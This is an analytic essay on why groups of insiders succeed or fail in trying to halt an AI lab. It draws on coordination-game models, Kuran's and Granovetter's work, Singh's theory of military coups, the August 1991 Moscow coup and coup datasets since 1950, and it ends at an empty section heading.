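# Why small groups of insiders succeed or fail when they try to halt an AI lab

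## Who can stop an AI lab from inside

An insider halt is an attempt by people inside an AI company, or lab, to stop or delay its development or release of AI systems. Insiders have tried to restrain their employers by dismissing a chief executive, resigning, signing letters and invoking formal powers. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. People still disagree about what the directors wanted, and the dismissal may not have been an attempt at a halt. Either way, the puzzle is why the dismissal did not last when the directors had undoubted legal authority to make it.

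### Offices and compliance

Directors can appoint and dismiss a lab's executives. OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a nonprofit that OpenAI (2023), announcing Altman's departure, called the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a journalist recalls asking one of the directors, Helen Toner, less than two months before the announcement whether she would really use her power under the company's charter to halt its work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most things. Toner demurred, and the question was still open when the board removed Altman.

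Executives allocate computing power, set release dates and decide much of what the directors hear. Senior researchers have skills that a lab can't quickly replace, so a handful of departures can set a project back. Ordinary staff are easier to replace individually, so their power comes mainly from acting in numbers too large for a lab to replace easily. As a lab grows, each employee's signature on a petition represents a smaller share of the staff. The reporter Stephanie Palazzolo put the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, which reduced the share each signature represents to about a tenth of what it was.

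A lab also relies on outsiders, chiefly investors, governments and the cloud providers that rent it computers. Anthropic filed papers to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found that the filing included $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A lab with commitments that large could stop training new models and keep selling its old ones, but it probably could not stop earning for long unless the people it owes were willing to wait.

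All of these people hold some mix of formal authority and power that lasts only while others cooperate. Formal authority is a right that the law or a company's charter gives to an office, such as the right to dismiss or to veto. A chief executive whom no engineer obeys still has formal authority but can do little with it. The two kinds of power can overlap. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say over the board, so the staff's numbers would give them formal power too.

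Formal authority depends on compliance more than it appears to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) suggested that leadership may rest on each person's expectation that the others will follow. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) argues that a written rule binds a leader when people would generally regard breaking it as disqualifying. By that test, a board's right to dismiss an executive is as strong as the willingness of staff and investors to abandon an executive who defies the board.

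### The two-person game

In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Suppose two senior researchers, Ada and Ben, want to delay a release but can do so only if both refuse to work on it. If both refuse, each gains 3. If only one refuses, the release goes ahead and that person loses 1, in pay or standing. Anyone who keeps working gets 0.

| | Ben refuses | Ben carries on |
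|---|---|---|
| **Ada refuses** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Ada carries on** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ada does better by refusing if she expects Ben to refuse (a payoff of 3 rather than 0), and by carrying on if she expects him to carry on (0 rather than −1). The same is true for Ben. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither gains by changing their choice alone. Either both refuse, or both keep preparing the release even though they both want a delay.

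Ada rarely knows what Ben will do, so she has to work with odds. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *b* her gain if it does and *k* her loss if it fails. Joining is then worth

*p·b* − (1 − *p*)·*k*

on average, and staying out is worth 0. She should join when *p·b* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*k*, which rearranges to

*p* > *k*/(*b* + *k*).

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, start from the same payoffs in a many-player model of military coups.

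With *b* = 3 and *k* = 1, as in the table, the bar is 1/4, so Ada should join if she gives the attempt better than a 0.25 chance. For a junior colleague who cares less about the release and whose visa depends on the job, *b* might be 1 and *k* might be 4, which raises the bar to 4/5, or 0.8. If both put the odds at 50%, Ada should join and her colleague should not. Only the ratio of *k* to *b* matters. Multiplying both by ten leaves the bar unchanged, so someone who thinks the stakes are enormous is no readier to act if failure would be proportionately worse for her.

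### Knowing what the others know

The term *p* is hard to estimate. In the two-person game, it is the chance that Ben refuses, which depends on his own estimate of the chance that Ada refuses. Schelling illustrates this problem with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, but the other's choice depends on where he or she expects to be looked for, and so on.

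People who will act only if others do need common knowledge to coordinate. In *Elevating Common Knowledge*, the political scientist Chwe (2015) defines this as a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. He imagines millions of people who would each march if a million others did. They may all stay at home, each with good reason, because the others are staying at home too. To get them to march, an organiser has to make the march common knowledge. Telling each person separately isn't enough, because nobody then learns what the others have heard.

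Chwe cites a field study by Eric Arias, who measured how a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence affected attitudes in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. People who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change. It did have an effect when it was broadcast over the village loudspeaker or played in community meetings. The study covered only one village and measured attitudes rather than action, but the content was the same in both conditions, and only people's awareness that others were listening differed. Similarly, an anonymous survey showing widespread worry in a lab about a release might change everyone's estimate of *p* if someone read the results out at a company meeting, but it would change nobody's if the results went only to the chief executive.

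People can also coordinate without talking if something in the situation stands out to all of them. Schelling called this a focal point. He tested the idea on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't consult, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. He also asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York who had received the same instructions. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them said noon.

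He applied the idea to riots. People in a crowd need to know when to act together, because anyone who acts alone is exposed, and the authorities can often find and remove a leader who might give the signal. An "incident" can replace the leader's signal because everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it. Inside a lab, an accident, a sudden dismissal or a release date could serve the same purpose. Plotters in military coups try to create the signal themselves by seizing the main radio station and announcing that they have already won, which the political scientist Naunihal Singh calls "making a fact".

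### Hidden opinions and thresholds

Ada's estimate of *p* will be badly off if her colleagues are hiding what they think. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it preference falsification when people publicly support what they privately oppose because of what others may do. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of being seen on a given side, which grow with that side's size, and the discomfort of professing something they don't believe. They leave out the benefits of a new order, since one person's support is too small to bring it about. As the opposition's expected size rises, people with milder objections also find it worth changing sides.

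A leadership that most people privately dislike can therefore look secure until a fairly small shock brings it down. Kuran's main case is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. The same pressures also work in the other direction, and many of the Shah's supporters joined the opposition once it looked likely to win. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a computer simulation of Kuran's theory, the collapses were sweeping but rare. Their rarity matters because people whose petition has just failed are easily tempted to explain the failure by assuming that their colleagues secretly agree with them.

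Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's participation threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Strikes were among his examples, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Thresholds connect to the rule for Ada because more participants usually raise *p* and lower *k*. They lower *k* because a company can sack one refuser much more easily than five hundred. If *b* is 1 and having others join cuts *k* from 4 to 1, the bar for *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

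In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one rioter because nobody else would be willing to join just one person.

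A reporter would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter warns that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an even starker case, a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

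Granovetter's example, in which the outcome depends on one person in a hundred, seems to overstate how much one person matters. Macy and Evtushenko point out that the people in his model are implausibly exact and will wait forever if they are one companion short. They reran the model with people whose probability of acting rises smoothly as numbers approach their threshold. At the lower of the noise levels they mainly use, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting joins about 45% of the time. That much randomness removed most of the unpredictability in the outcome, and its effect was stronger in larger groups. It could even start a cascade in a group with too few natural instigators. These results come from simulations, and Granovetter's article had no empirical test either. Still, a failed attempt in a lab of thousands is probably better explained by a wide gap in thresholds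 than by one missing person. Hundreds may be willing to be the five-hundredth signatory while hardly anyone is willing to be the tenth. Staff also see their own team more clearly than the whole company, so a cascade can stall in one building while people in the next are waiting for it.

### Free riding and plain disagreement

The argument so far assumes that Ada will refuse if she can count on Ben, but she may prefer to let the others sign. A pause benefits everyone who wanted one, including those who didn't sign, and in a company of 3,000 one signature almost never decides the outcome. This is free riding, which has a different structure from the problem discussed so far. Myerson illustrates it with the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore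 does better by defecting, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 2 against 0). Common knowledge doesn't help here, because being certain that Ben will sign only makes it safer for Ada not to.

Continuing relationships can help colleagues cooperate. In Myerson's example, the same two people play a prisoners' dilemma and then a coordination game, which is worth 5 to each if they are on good terms and 2 if they are on bad terms. Cheating in the first game gains a player 2 but loses them 3 in the second, so neither benefits overall from cheating. Colleagues are in something like that position if they expect to keep working together rather than leave soon. Baker and colleagues' model rules out free riding by assuming that only participants collect *b*. For the rule to apply in a large lab, *b* must likewise mean whatever a person gets from having taken part, such as a clear conscience or the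 respect of colleagues.

An attempt may also fail because most colleagues don't want the halt. In that case *b* is negative and no value of *p* is high enough. Baker and colleagues put this condition first in their model, where the game ends if overthrow would bring the participants no benefit. OpenAI in 2023 may have been a case of it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the reporter Keach Hagey's account, the directors had lost their trust in Altman but could not persuade the company's managers and staff to support replacing him. That is consistent with a staff who wanted him back, but also with one in which many people privately doubted him and expected no one to join them. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, which indicates what evidence would distinguish the two. If the silent majority would secretly vote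 for a halt, organisers have a coordination problem, but better organisation won't help them if it would vote against one.

### What the word "coup" gets wrong

Writers began comparing Altman's firing to a coup almost immediately. Every's *The King Is Back in the Castle* (2023) calls it a "board-led coup", though a "bloodless and polite" one. The comparison has some merit. In a book reviewed by Good Authority, Singh argues that military coups are coordination games, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular side. The reviewer concedes having been wrong to use opinion polls to argue that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely.

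But unlike soldiers who seize a president, directors who dismiss a chief executive are using a legal power, and staff who threaten to resign are generally within their rights. The election view also deserves more weight in an office than in a barracks, because employees can read a letter, argue about it for days and ask each other what they think, which gives their actual opinions more chance to count.

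Nobody at a lab risks death, which lowers the chance of success that insiders need before acting. If failure means a firing squad, the loss from failing (*k*) might be 99 times the gain from succeeding (*b*), and a plotter would want a 99% chance of success before moving. If failure means looking for another job in an industry short of good researchers, *k* may well be smaller than *b*, in which case a chance below 50% is enough. Insider halts should therefore be easier to start than coups, but not necessarily easier to win, because the people who rally to the leadership risk just as little.

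People who halt a lab also need the work to stay stopped, whereas plotters who capture a government can start giving orders to the whole country. Colleagues who want to continue the work can resign and take much of what they know to a competitor.

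## How coups succeed or fail: Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Nearly every senior commander obeyed their orders, yet the plotters gave up within three days. Naunihal Singh, who studies the episode in his book on coups, argues that officers in a coup mostly do what they expect other officers to do, and that a side with far more soldiers can lose because officers expect it to.

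### Backing the likely winner

Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, took the battle view that Singh rejects and stressed speed, secrecy and tactical skill. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) sets out Singh's case against both that view and the election view. Singh argues that both sides in a coup want to rule an intact country, so they hold back their firepower and usually surrender or flee once they start to lose. As evidence against the election view, he reports that most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

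Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants, mainly in Ghana. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes the definitions used in that count. An attempt is an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. It succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over. Altman's removal from OpenAI lasted five days, so it would not have counted as a success. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports 238 successes in Singh's data, about half of the attempts.

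Officers may back a side they dislike because they don't want to end up on the losing one. They may also fear dragging the country into civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls officers who gave that fear as their reason for backing the side that was starting to win, although they preferred the other.

Ada and Ben both wanted the same thing, so their game differs a little from the one Singh uses. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, his is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want different outcomes but would each rather give way than end up apart. In an invented example, a colonel who prefers the president gets 2 if he and the rest of the army back the president, 1 if they all back the plotters, and 0 if he ends up on the opposite side from everyone else. If *q* is the chance that the others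 back the plotters, joining the plotters is worth *q* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *q*), so he should join once *q* passes 2/3. A colonel who prefers the plotters has the reverse payoffs and should join once *q* passes 1/3. Their politics affect what they do only when *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3.

Now suppose that a split in the army means civil war, which both colonels value at −4 rather than 0. The loyal colonel's switching point falls to 6/11, or about 0.55, and the other's rises to 5/11, or about 0.45. The more officers dread fighting each other, the narrower the range in which their own preferences affect what they do. That would explain how people with strong political views could truthfully tell Singh that those views hardly mattered.

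### Why generals do better than sergeants

*The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) reports Singh's coup success rates by the leaders' rank. The last column shows how each group can influence what other officers expect.

| Leaders | Usual ranks | Succeeded | Means of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Generals | Almost 70% | Calling meetings and issuing orders |
| Middle | Majors to colonels | Just over 40% | Moving the fighting units they command |
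| Bottom | Captains and below, including enlisted men | Under 30% | Seizing a broadcaster |

A general can summon the other commanders, tell them that the matter is settled and let each of them see that nobody in the room objects. This makes the coup common knowledge among the commanders before any tanks move. A colonel can't summon other colonels, but he can put his troops where everyone will see them. A sergeant can do neither, so he has to fight his way into a radio station to reach the whole army at once. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap when they sorted plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite rather than strictly by rank.

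The gap has other possible causes, though. Hale points out that when the top commanders lead a coup, officers in the middle carry out orders as usual. Sutton (2016) suggests in *Seizing Power* that higher rank may just bring more hard power. Plotters also choose when to move, and Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that success rates therefore measure the odds at which they find the risk worth taking. A general with a comfortable position to lose might wait for better odds than a desperate sergeant would accept. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations. Moscow is a useful case because the plotters lost despite having rank, obedience and firepower on their side.

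### Making a fact

Sutton describes "making a fact" as a bluff in which the plotters convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, and the officers then join because they believe it. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh explains how plotters do this. They first raise doubts about whether the government is still in charge. They take over the main television and radio stations and shut down the ones they aren't using, so people hear only one account of events.

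Then the plotters announce that they have already succeeded. The announcement is usually premature, but it becomes true if unit commanders believe it, because they will then support the new rulers and suppress opposition. Orbach stresses that the content of the broadcast matters to Singh. Plotters waste airtime by explaining why their cause is just, because officers want to know who else has joined.

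A coup is more likely to succeed if a known general announces it in person. Viewers will assume that he expects to win, because someone bluffing would be reluctant to take the risk of showing his face. The plotters also need to show that no one is resisting. They occupy symbolic places, such as the parliament and the airport, and avoid shooting, since violence suggests that somebody is fighting back.

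Finally, waverers must see no sign that others are holding out. During a coup attempt in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in military uniform to oppose it, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. Every officer who saw the king knew that other officers were watching too.

### Three days in Moscow

Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August 1991 that would have given the Soviet republics much more independence. Eight officials formed a State Committee for the State of Emergency to stop the signing. They included the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister Boris Pugo and the vice-president Gennady Yanayev. Between them they were in charge of the army, the secret services, the police and state television. On 18 August their envoys flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare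 an emergency or resign. He refused, and they kept him there with his telephone lines cut.

The top commanders learned of the plan at a meeting that Yazov called. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a study from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, places the meeting at 8 am on 18 August and finds no evidence that any general present refused his orders. Foye (1991), in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces*, cites Yurii Yashin, one of Yazov's deputies, who said it took place at 6 am on the 19th. Tanks were entering Moscow on the morning of the 19th, and state television was showing *Swan Lake*, with bulletins announcing that Gorbachev was ill and a committee had taken over. For a few hours the takeover looked complete, and that day's Associated Press dispatch, republished as Imse (2021), *Soviet Hard-liners Seize Power From Gorbachev*, reported it as something that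 had already happened.

The plotters hadn't arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, which was still part of the Soviet Union. That morning his closest allies crowded into the living room of his country house, joined by the mayor of Leningrad (Burbulis and Berdy, *The Inside Story of the Failed Coup*). Yeltsin's telephone still worked. An adviser in Moscow who rang looking for a colleague got Yeltsin himself, who told him they were writing an appeal to the nation (Kachurovskaya and Fishman 2016, *Russia's Brightest Moment*). Yeltsin's motorcade drove into the city, to the parliament building known as the White House. At about noon he climbed onto an armoured vehicle and read out the appeal, which called the events a coup and urged a national strike. CNN was filming (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *The August Coup*). Most accounts call the vehicle a tank,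 but Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, identifies it as an armoured personnel carrier.

The committee held a press conference the same day. When a reporter asked Yanayev whether he was taking part in a coup, he could not stop his hands from shaking. A leader's public appearance is supposed to give waverers confidence, but officers who watched could see that Yanayev was frightened, and they knew their colleagues could see it too.

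Meanwhile, Yeltsin's men made it look as though troops were changing sides. Pavel Felgenhauer, a military correspondent who was in the White House, describes the events in *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* (The Moscow Times). The tanks outside had no ammunition, but Yeltsin's men persuaded a major to move six of them close to the building so that they looked like a defence. Officers inside then phoned friends in the military to say that "part of the Tamanskaya division has turned coat", which spread panic in the Defence Ministry. At 10 pm, a battalion of paratroopers under General Alexander Lebed arrived with orders to "secure" the building. One of the defenders' commanders thought an attack was starting and had demonstrators climb onto the vehicles and sit on the hatches. Lebed's men left the next morning without explaining why.

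By 20 August commanders were watching one another. Around midday the airborne commander, Pavel Grachev, met other generals and KGB officials to plan an assault on the White House. Grachev later testified that he thought the operation a "dubious idea" but that "I kept my opinion to myself." Another general at the meeting confirmed that nobody refused his task. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* also reports that Grachev and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were negotiating privately with Yeltsin's side and promising to defy an order to attack. This is an unusually clear case of Kuran's preference falsification, because everyone at the meeting heard only agreement while at least one of them was arranging not to carry out the plan.

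Others waited. The commander in Leningrad had gone on television to announce the emergency, but by the early hours of 21 August he had declared himself neutral. Mikhail Kolesnikov, the acting head of the ground forces, told Felgenhauer that he had gone to help impose martial law in Moscow, asked what troops were available, then said he was going home for a nap and advised the staff to do the same. On the evening of the 20th, according to Foye, a rumour spread that Yazov had resigned from the committee because of ill health, and officials immediately denied it.

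That night three young men died under armoured vehicles in an underpass. Foreign radio stations reported that the assault had begun (Carnegie Endowment, 2011), but it never came. Yazov halted the troops after a deputy described the size of the crowd around the White House, and Kryuchkov rang Yeltsin's office to say that the tanks would leave in the morning. On the 21st Yazov told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games", and the assembled high command ordered the troops out of Moscow. Even then, a member of the Russian parliament complained that "no one knows what's going on" (National Security Archive, *Emergency Session of the Supreme Soviet of the RSFSR*, 1991). Gorbachev was back in Moscow that evening. The police arrested the surviving plotters, and parliament gave them an amnesty in 1994 (The Moscow Times, 2019).

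### Rumours, crowds and the order to shoot

Historians disagree about why the assault never came. Singh, as summarised by Orbach, argues that Yeltsin's side used misinformation to convince the army and the public that the committee was weak and that soldiers were deserting it. This made the plotters almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey, so they called off the attack. Savranskaya argues that key units did disobey and side with Yeltsin, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the KGB's Alpha assault unit refused to fire on people. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* rejects the idea of a mutiny, concluding that only a few troops changed sides and that Yazov held back because storming the building would have killed many civilians and perhaps started a civil war.

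If few soldiers really defected, the phone calls from the White House look more important, because generals would have been reacting to reports of defections that mostly hadn't happened. But the crowd was real. Felgenhauer writes of thousands of people, and Kachurovskaya and Fishman of hundreds of thousands. Because of the crowd, an officer who stayed on the committee's side might have to order troops to shoot people. Commanders at every level were willing to move troops into Moscow, but far fewer were willing to give that order.

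They also had reason to doubt that anyone would protect them afterwards. The Moscow Times (2011) describes how the general who broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989 on the Kremlin's orders became the scapegoat for the deaths. Lebed, who had served there, said that from 1988 he never received a written order to deploy troops against civilians, only phone calls. An officer with that experience might expect to be blamed for shooting civilians even if the coup succeeded.

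The battle view can also be partly defended. Felgenhauer estimates that the whole force in Moscow was at most 20,000 men, with no effective unified command, whereas China had sent more than 100,000 into Beijing in 1989. The committee could probably have taken the White House, which had only about a hundred guns, but it might not have been able to control the city afterwards. To explain why the committee didn't bring in more men, Felgenhauer suggests that the generals thought the sight of armour would be enough. If so, they were relying on making a fact and had no plan for what to do if that failed.

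### Objections to Singh

The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, suggests that a message may convince people only when they already think the regime illegitimate, in which case expectations may just follow popularity. Singh had already answered a version of this objection in a post for Good Authority. He found that plotters gave very little thought to how the public would react, and that attempts were no less likely to succeed against governments one would expect to be fairly popular, such as democracies or those presiding over fast growth. Crowds do cheer successful coups, but by then opportunists have joined in and supporters of the old government are keeping quiet, so the cheering can't explain the success.

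Singh admits that his evidence on whether public opinion prompts coup attempts is indirect, because most of these countries have no polling data. His tests of outcomes use similar proxies, such as a country's growth rate, which is a poor guide to what its colonels think of the president. His reply therefore works well against the claim that the public decides coups, but less well against the claim that officers' own loyalties decide them. Rabinowitz cites a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messaging but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

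Orbach supports the point about loyalty with two older cases. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers wouldn't follow the plotters while he was alive, and assurances that the whole army had joined stopped working once people learned he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied the centre of the city, and some senior officers leaned towards them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. Both cases can be described as coordination, since each general can predict from an emperor's order what the others will do. But the generals in Tokyo could do so only because they believed the emperor was divine. Ideology therefore helps determine whose word can settle the matter, even if it may not decide which side each officer joins.

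The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 is harder for Singh's theory to explain. The plotters seized broadcasters and announced their success, as he would recommend. President Erdoğan then reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh told On the Media that the plotters had botched it by having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and by failing to shut down CNN Türk before Erdoğan appeared on it. He may well be right, but a critic could fairly object that any failed broadcast will look bad afterwards. To test the theory properly, somebody would have to judge the broadcasts without knowing how the coups ended.

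Hindsight also affects the interviews. Singh told Democracy Paradox that he typically spent about six hours with a participant and then talked to others who knew that person. Even so, some plotters told him convincingly that they had acted because a leader had turned against democracy, and he later learned that they had begun plotting years earlier, when the situation was very different. Soviet commanders had even more reason to embellish their stories. Shaposhnikov later claimed that he had been ready to launch an air attack on the Kremlin. Yashin maintained that the high command had ordered the withdrawal before anyone knew the coup would fail. Officers who say they backed a side they disliked because it was winning are somewhat easier to believe, since the admission doesn't flatter them much. Seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana, so it is hard to know how far such testimony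 applies elsewhere.

### Questions for insiders at a lab

Even if Singh is only partly right, his account suggests that an attempt to halt a lab may depend on who can speak to everyone first. A board or a chief executive can call a meeting of the whole company. A group of researchers is more like the captains and sergeants, and may need an open letter or a newspaper. Private messages don't create common knowledge, and Singh argued that Twitter doesn't either.

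An hour after the announcement, staff who are unsure will judge who is winning by whether senior people have put their names to the decision and whether anyone respected is openly refusing to accept it. If the announcement gives the reasons but doesn't make clear who supports the decision, they will have to guess, probably by asking each other.

The outcome also depends on whether the removed leader and other potential opponents can still communicate. A company can close an executive's account in minutes, but it can't take away their phone or their friends' numbers. The Moscow plotters cut off Gorbachev, the man they were removing, but lost to Yeltsin, whom they had left at home with a working telephone.

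## A formal model of coups and the record since 1950

An officer in Moscow had to guess what thousands of other officers would do, which is harder than Ada's guess about Ben. Economists often model such situations as a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different private estimate of the odds. Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993. Ada's rule came from the payoffs used by Baker and colleagues, who have fitted a version of the global game to about seventy years of coups.

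### From two players to thousands

Incumbent strength, θ (theta), is the share of the relevant people who must join an attempt before the current leadership gives way. If θ is 0.4, the attempt succeeds when at least 40% join. An incumbent with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. As before, people who join gain *b* if the attempt succeeds and lose *k* if it fails, while people who stay out get 0.

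If everyone knew θ exactly, and knew that the others knew it, two outcomes would be possible for any value between 0 and 1: everyone joins and wins, or nobody joins. To get a single prediction, Baker and colleagues give each person a private signal, an estimate of θ that is right on average but a little off for each individual. Each person then joins if their estimate is at or below a certain cutoff and stays out otherwise.

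The cutoff comes from two chains of reasoning. Someone who is sure that θ is below 0 will join whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly higher estimate expects that some colleagues probably have estimates that low and will join, which makes joining more attractive, and the same reasoning then extends to people with still higher estimates. The second chain starts with people who are sure that θ is above 1 and will stay out whatever the others do, and it extends to people with lower estimates. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses a simple version in which the two chains meet at a single cutoff.

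To find how strong an incumbent can be and still fall, suppose Ada's estimate is exactly at the cutoff. If the estimates are very precise, she knows θ almost exactly, but she doesn't know how her estimate ranks among her colleagues'. From her point of view, the share of colleagues with lower estimates, who will join, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If θ* is the strength of the strongest incumbent who can fall, the attempt needs a turnout of at least θ*, and for Ada the chance of that is 1 − θ*.

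At the cutoff she must be indifferent between joining and staying out. By the individual rule, that happens when the chance of success is *k*/(*b* + *k*). So

1 − θ* = *k*/(*b* + *k*), which gives θ* = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

An attempt succeeds when θ is at or below θ* and fails when θ is above it. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 1, θ* is 0.75, so a leadership that would give way if three-quarters of its staff refused can be beaten. With *b* = 1 and *k* = 4, θ* is only 0.2. A leadership that would give way if 30% refused is then safe, even though all staff would gain from a successful attempt and know θ almost exactly. More precise estimates don't help, because the leadership's weakness still isn't common knowledge and each person can't tell which side of the cutoff the others' estimates are on.

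### How one person's risk affects everyone

When failure would hurt participants more, each person becomes more cautious and expects the others to be more cautious too. The second effect is easy to underestimate. In Lukyanov's version, suppose private estimates are off by at most 0.1 in either direction. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 1, people join if their estimate is 0.80 or lower.

If only Ada's stakes change, to *b* = 1 and *k* = 4, she needs an 80% chance of success instead of 25%, so she joins only if her estimate is 0.69 or lower. In a large company, her change alone doesn't affect the outcome. But if everyone's stakes change in the same way and everyone adopts the 0.69 cutoff, turnout falls, and the strength of the strongest incumbent they can remove drops from 0.75 to about 0.66. A cutoff of 0.69 is then too high, so people lower it to about 0.60. This reduces turnout again, and the process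 continues until the cutoff reaches 0.14 and θ* reaches 0.2. The change in Ada's own stakes lowered her cutoff by 0.11, and her expectations about everyone else lowered it by another 0.55.

A threat that frightens half the staff should therefore make the other half more cautious too, and protecting people from retaliation should embolden colleagues who never needed the protection.

People may not follow this chain of reasoning to its end. Baker and colleagues cite Heinemann (2024), who found only limited support for global-game predictions in coordination experiments, and Helland and colleagues (2021), who found that a theory in which people reason only a few steps ahead often fits behaviour better. Someone who stopped after the two steps above would use a cutoff of 0.60 rather than 0.14. Harsher consequences for failure would still make an attempt harder, but by much less than the formula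 implies.

### The record since 1950

Baker and colleagues use the Cline Center's coup data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, which gives 10,764 country-years. Coup attempts occurred in 839 of these, or about 8%, and succeeded in 376. The data don't include the number of people who joined, so Baker and colleagues infer the strength of each attempt from the type of coup recorded. In their model, an attempt is "weak" if fewer than 10% of potential participants joined and "strong" if more than 90% did.

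| Strength | How the coders classed it | Country-years | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Conspiracy | 198 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Neither | 559 | 305 (55%) |
| Strong | Popular revolt | 82 | 71 (87%) |

In these figures, turnout seems to decide coups partly because of how the categories are defined. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv, quotes the codebook, which defines a conspiracy as a plot "discovered and disrupted in the planning stages". The Cline Center (2022) likewise lists "thwarted conspiracies" as one of three possible outcomes, alongside successful coups and failed attempts. None of the 198 weak attempts could have counted as a success, because a plot that succeeded would have gone into another category.

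The figure for strong attempts has a milder version of the same problem. The codebook defines a popular revolt as an irregular change of regime in which a mass rebellion overthrows the leader or brings about a change of leadership. The coders evidently applied the label to 11 failures too, but a definition that describes success will tend to select successful cases. Powell and Thyne (2011) exclude popular movements from their coup dataset to avoid mixing different kinds of event. That leaves the 559 intermediate cases, which succeeded slightly more than half the time and contain no information about turnout.

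The overall success rate also depends on the definitions. It is 45% if foiled plots count as attempts and 59% if they don't. The current version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which counts separate events rather than country-years, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. Those counts give success rates of 41% with conspiracies included and 54% without them. In another dataset, Colpus, about half of the attempts since 1946 failed, according to Timoneda. It is therefore reasonable to say that about half of the coups that were launched succeeded.

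Baker and colleagues then estimate what lies behind *b* and θ. Attempts were rarer in countries that were richer, more democratic or growing faster, and in those whose regimes had lasted longer. They interpret this as a lower gain from a coup in those countries. Making every country in a simulation more democratic by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample) reduces coups by about 7%. When they instead simulate more reliable information, the number of successes barely changes, but large failed attempts drop from three to about one. That drop is based on very few cases, and the estimate of how noisy people's signals are relies partly on small attempts that succeeded, which the definitions rule out.

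All of these results also depend on the strong assumption that people attempt a coup whenever *b* is positive. In the model, the incumbent's strength can affect only whether the attempt succeeds. Real plotters presumably consider that strength before they act.

### Choosing the moment

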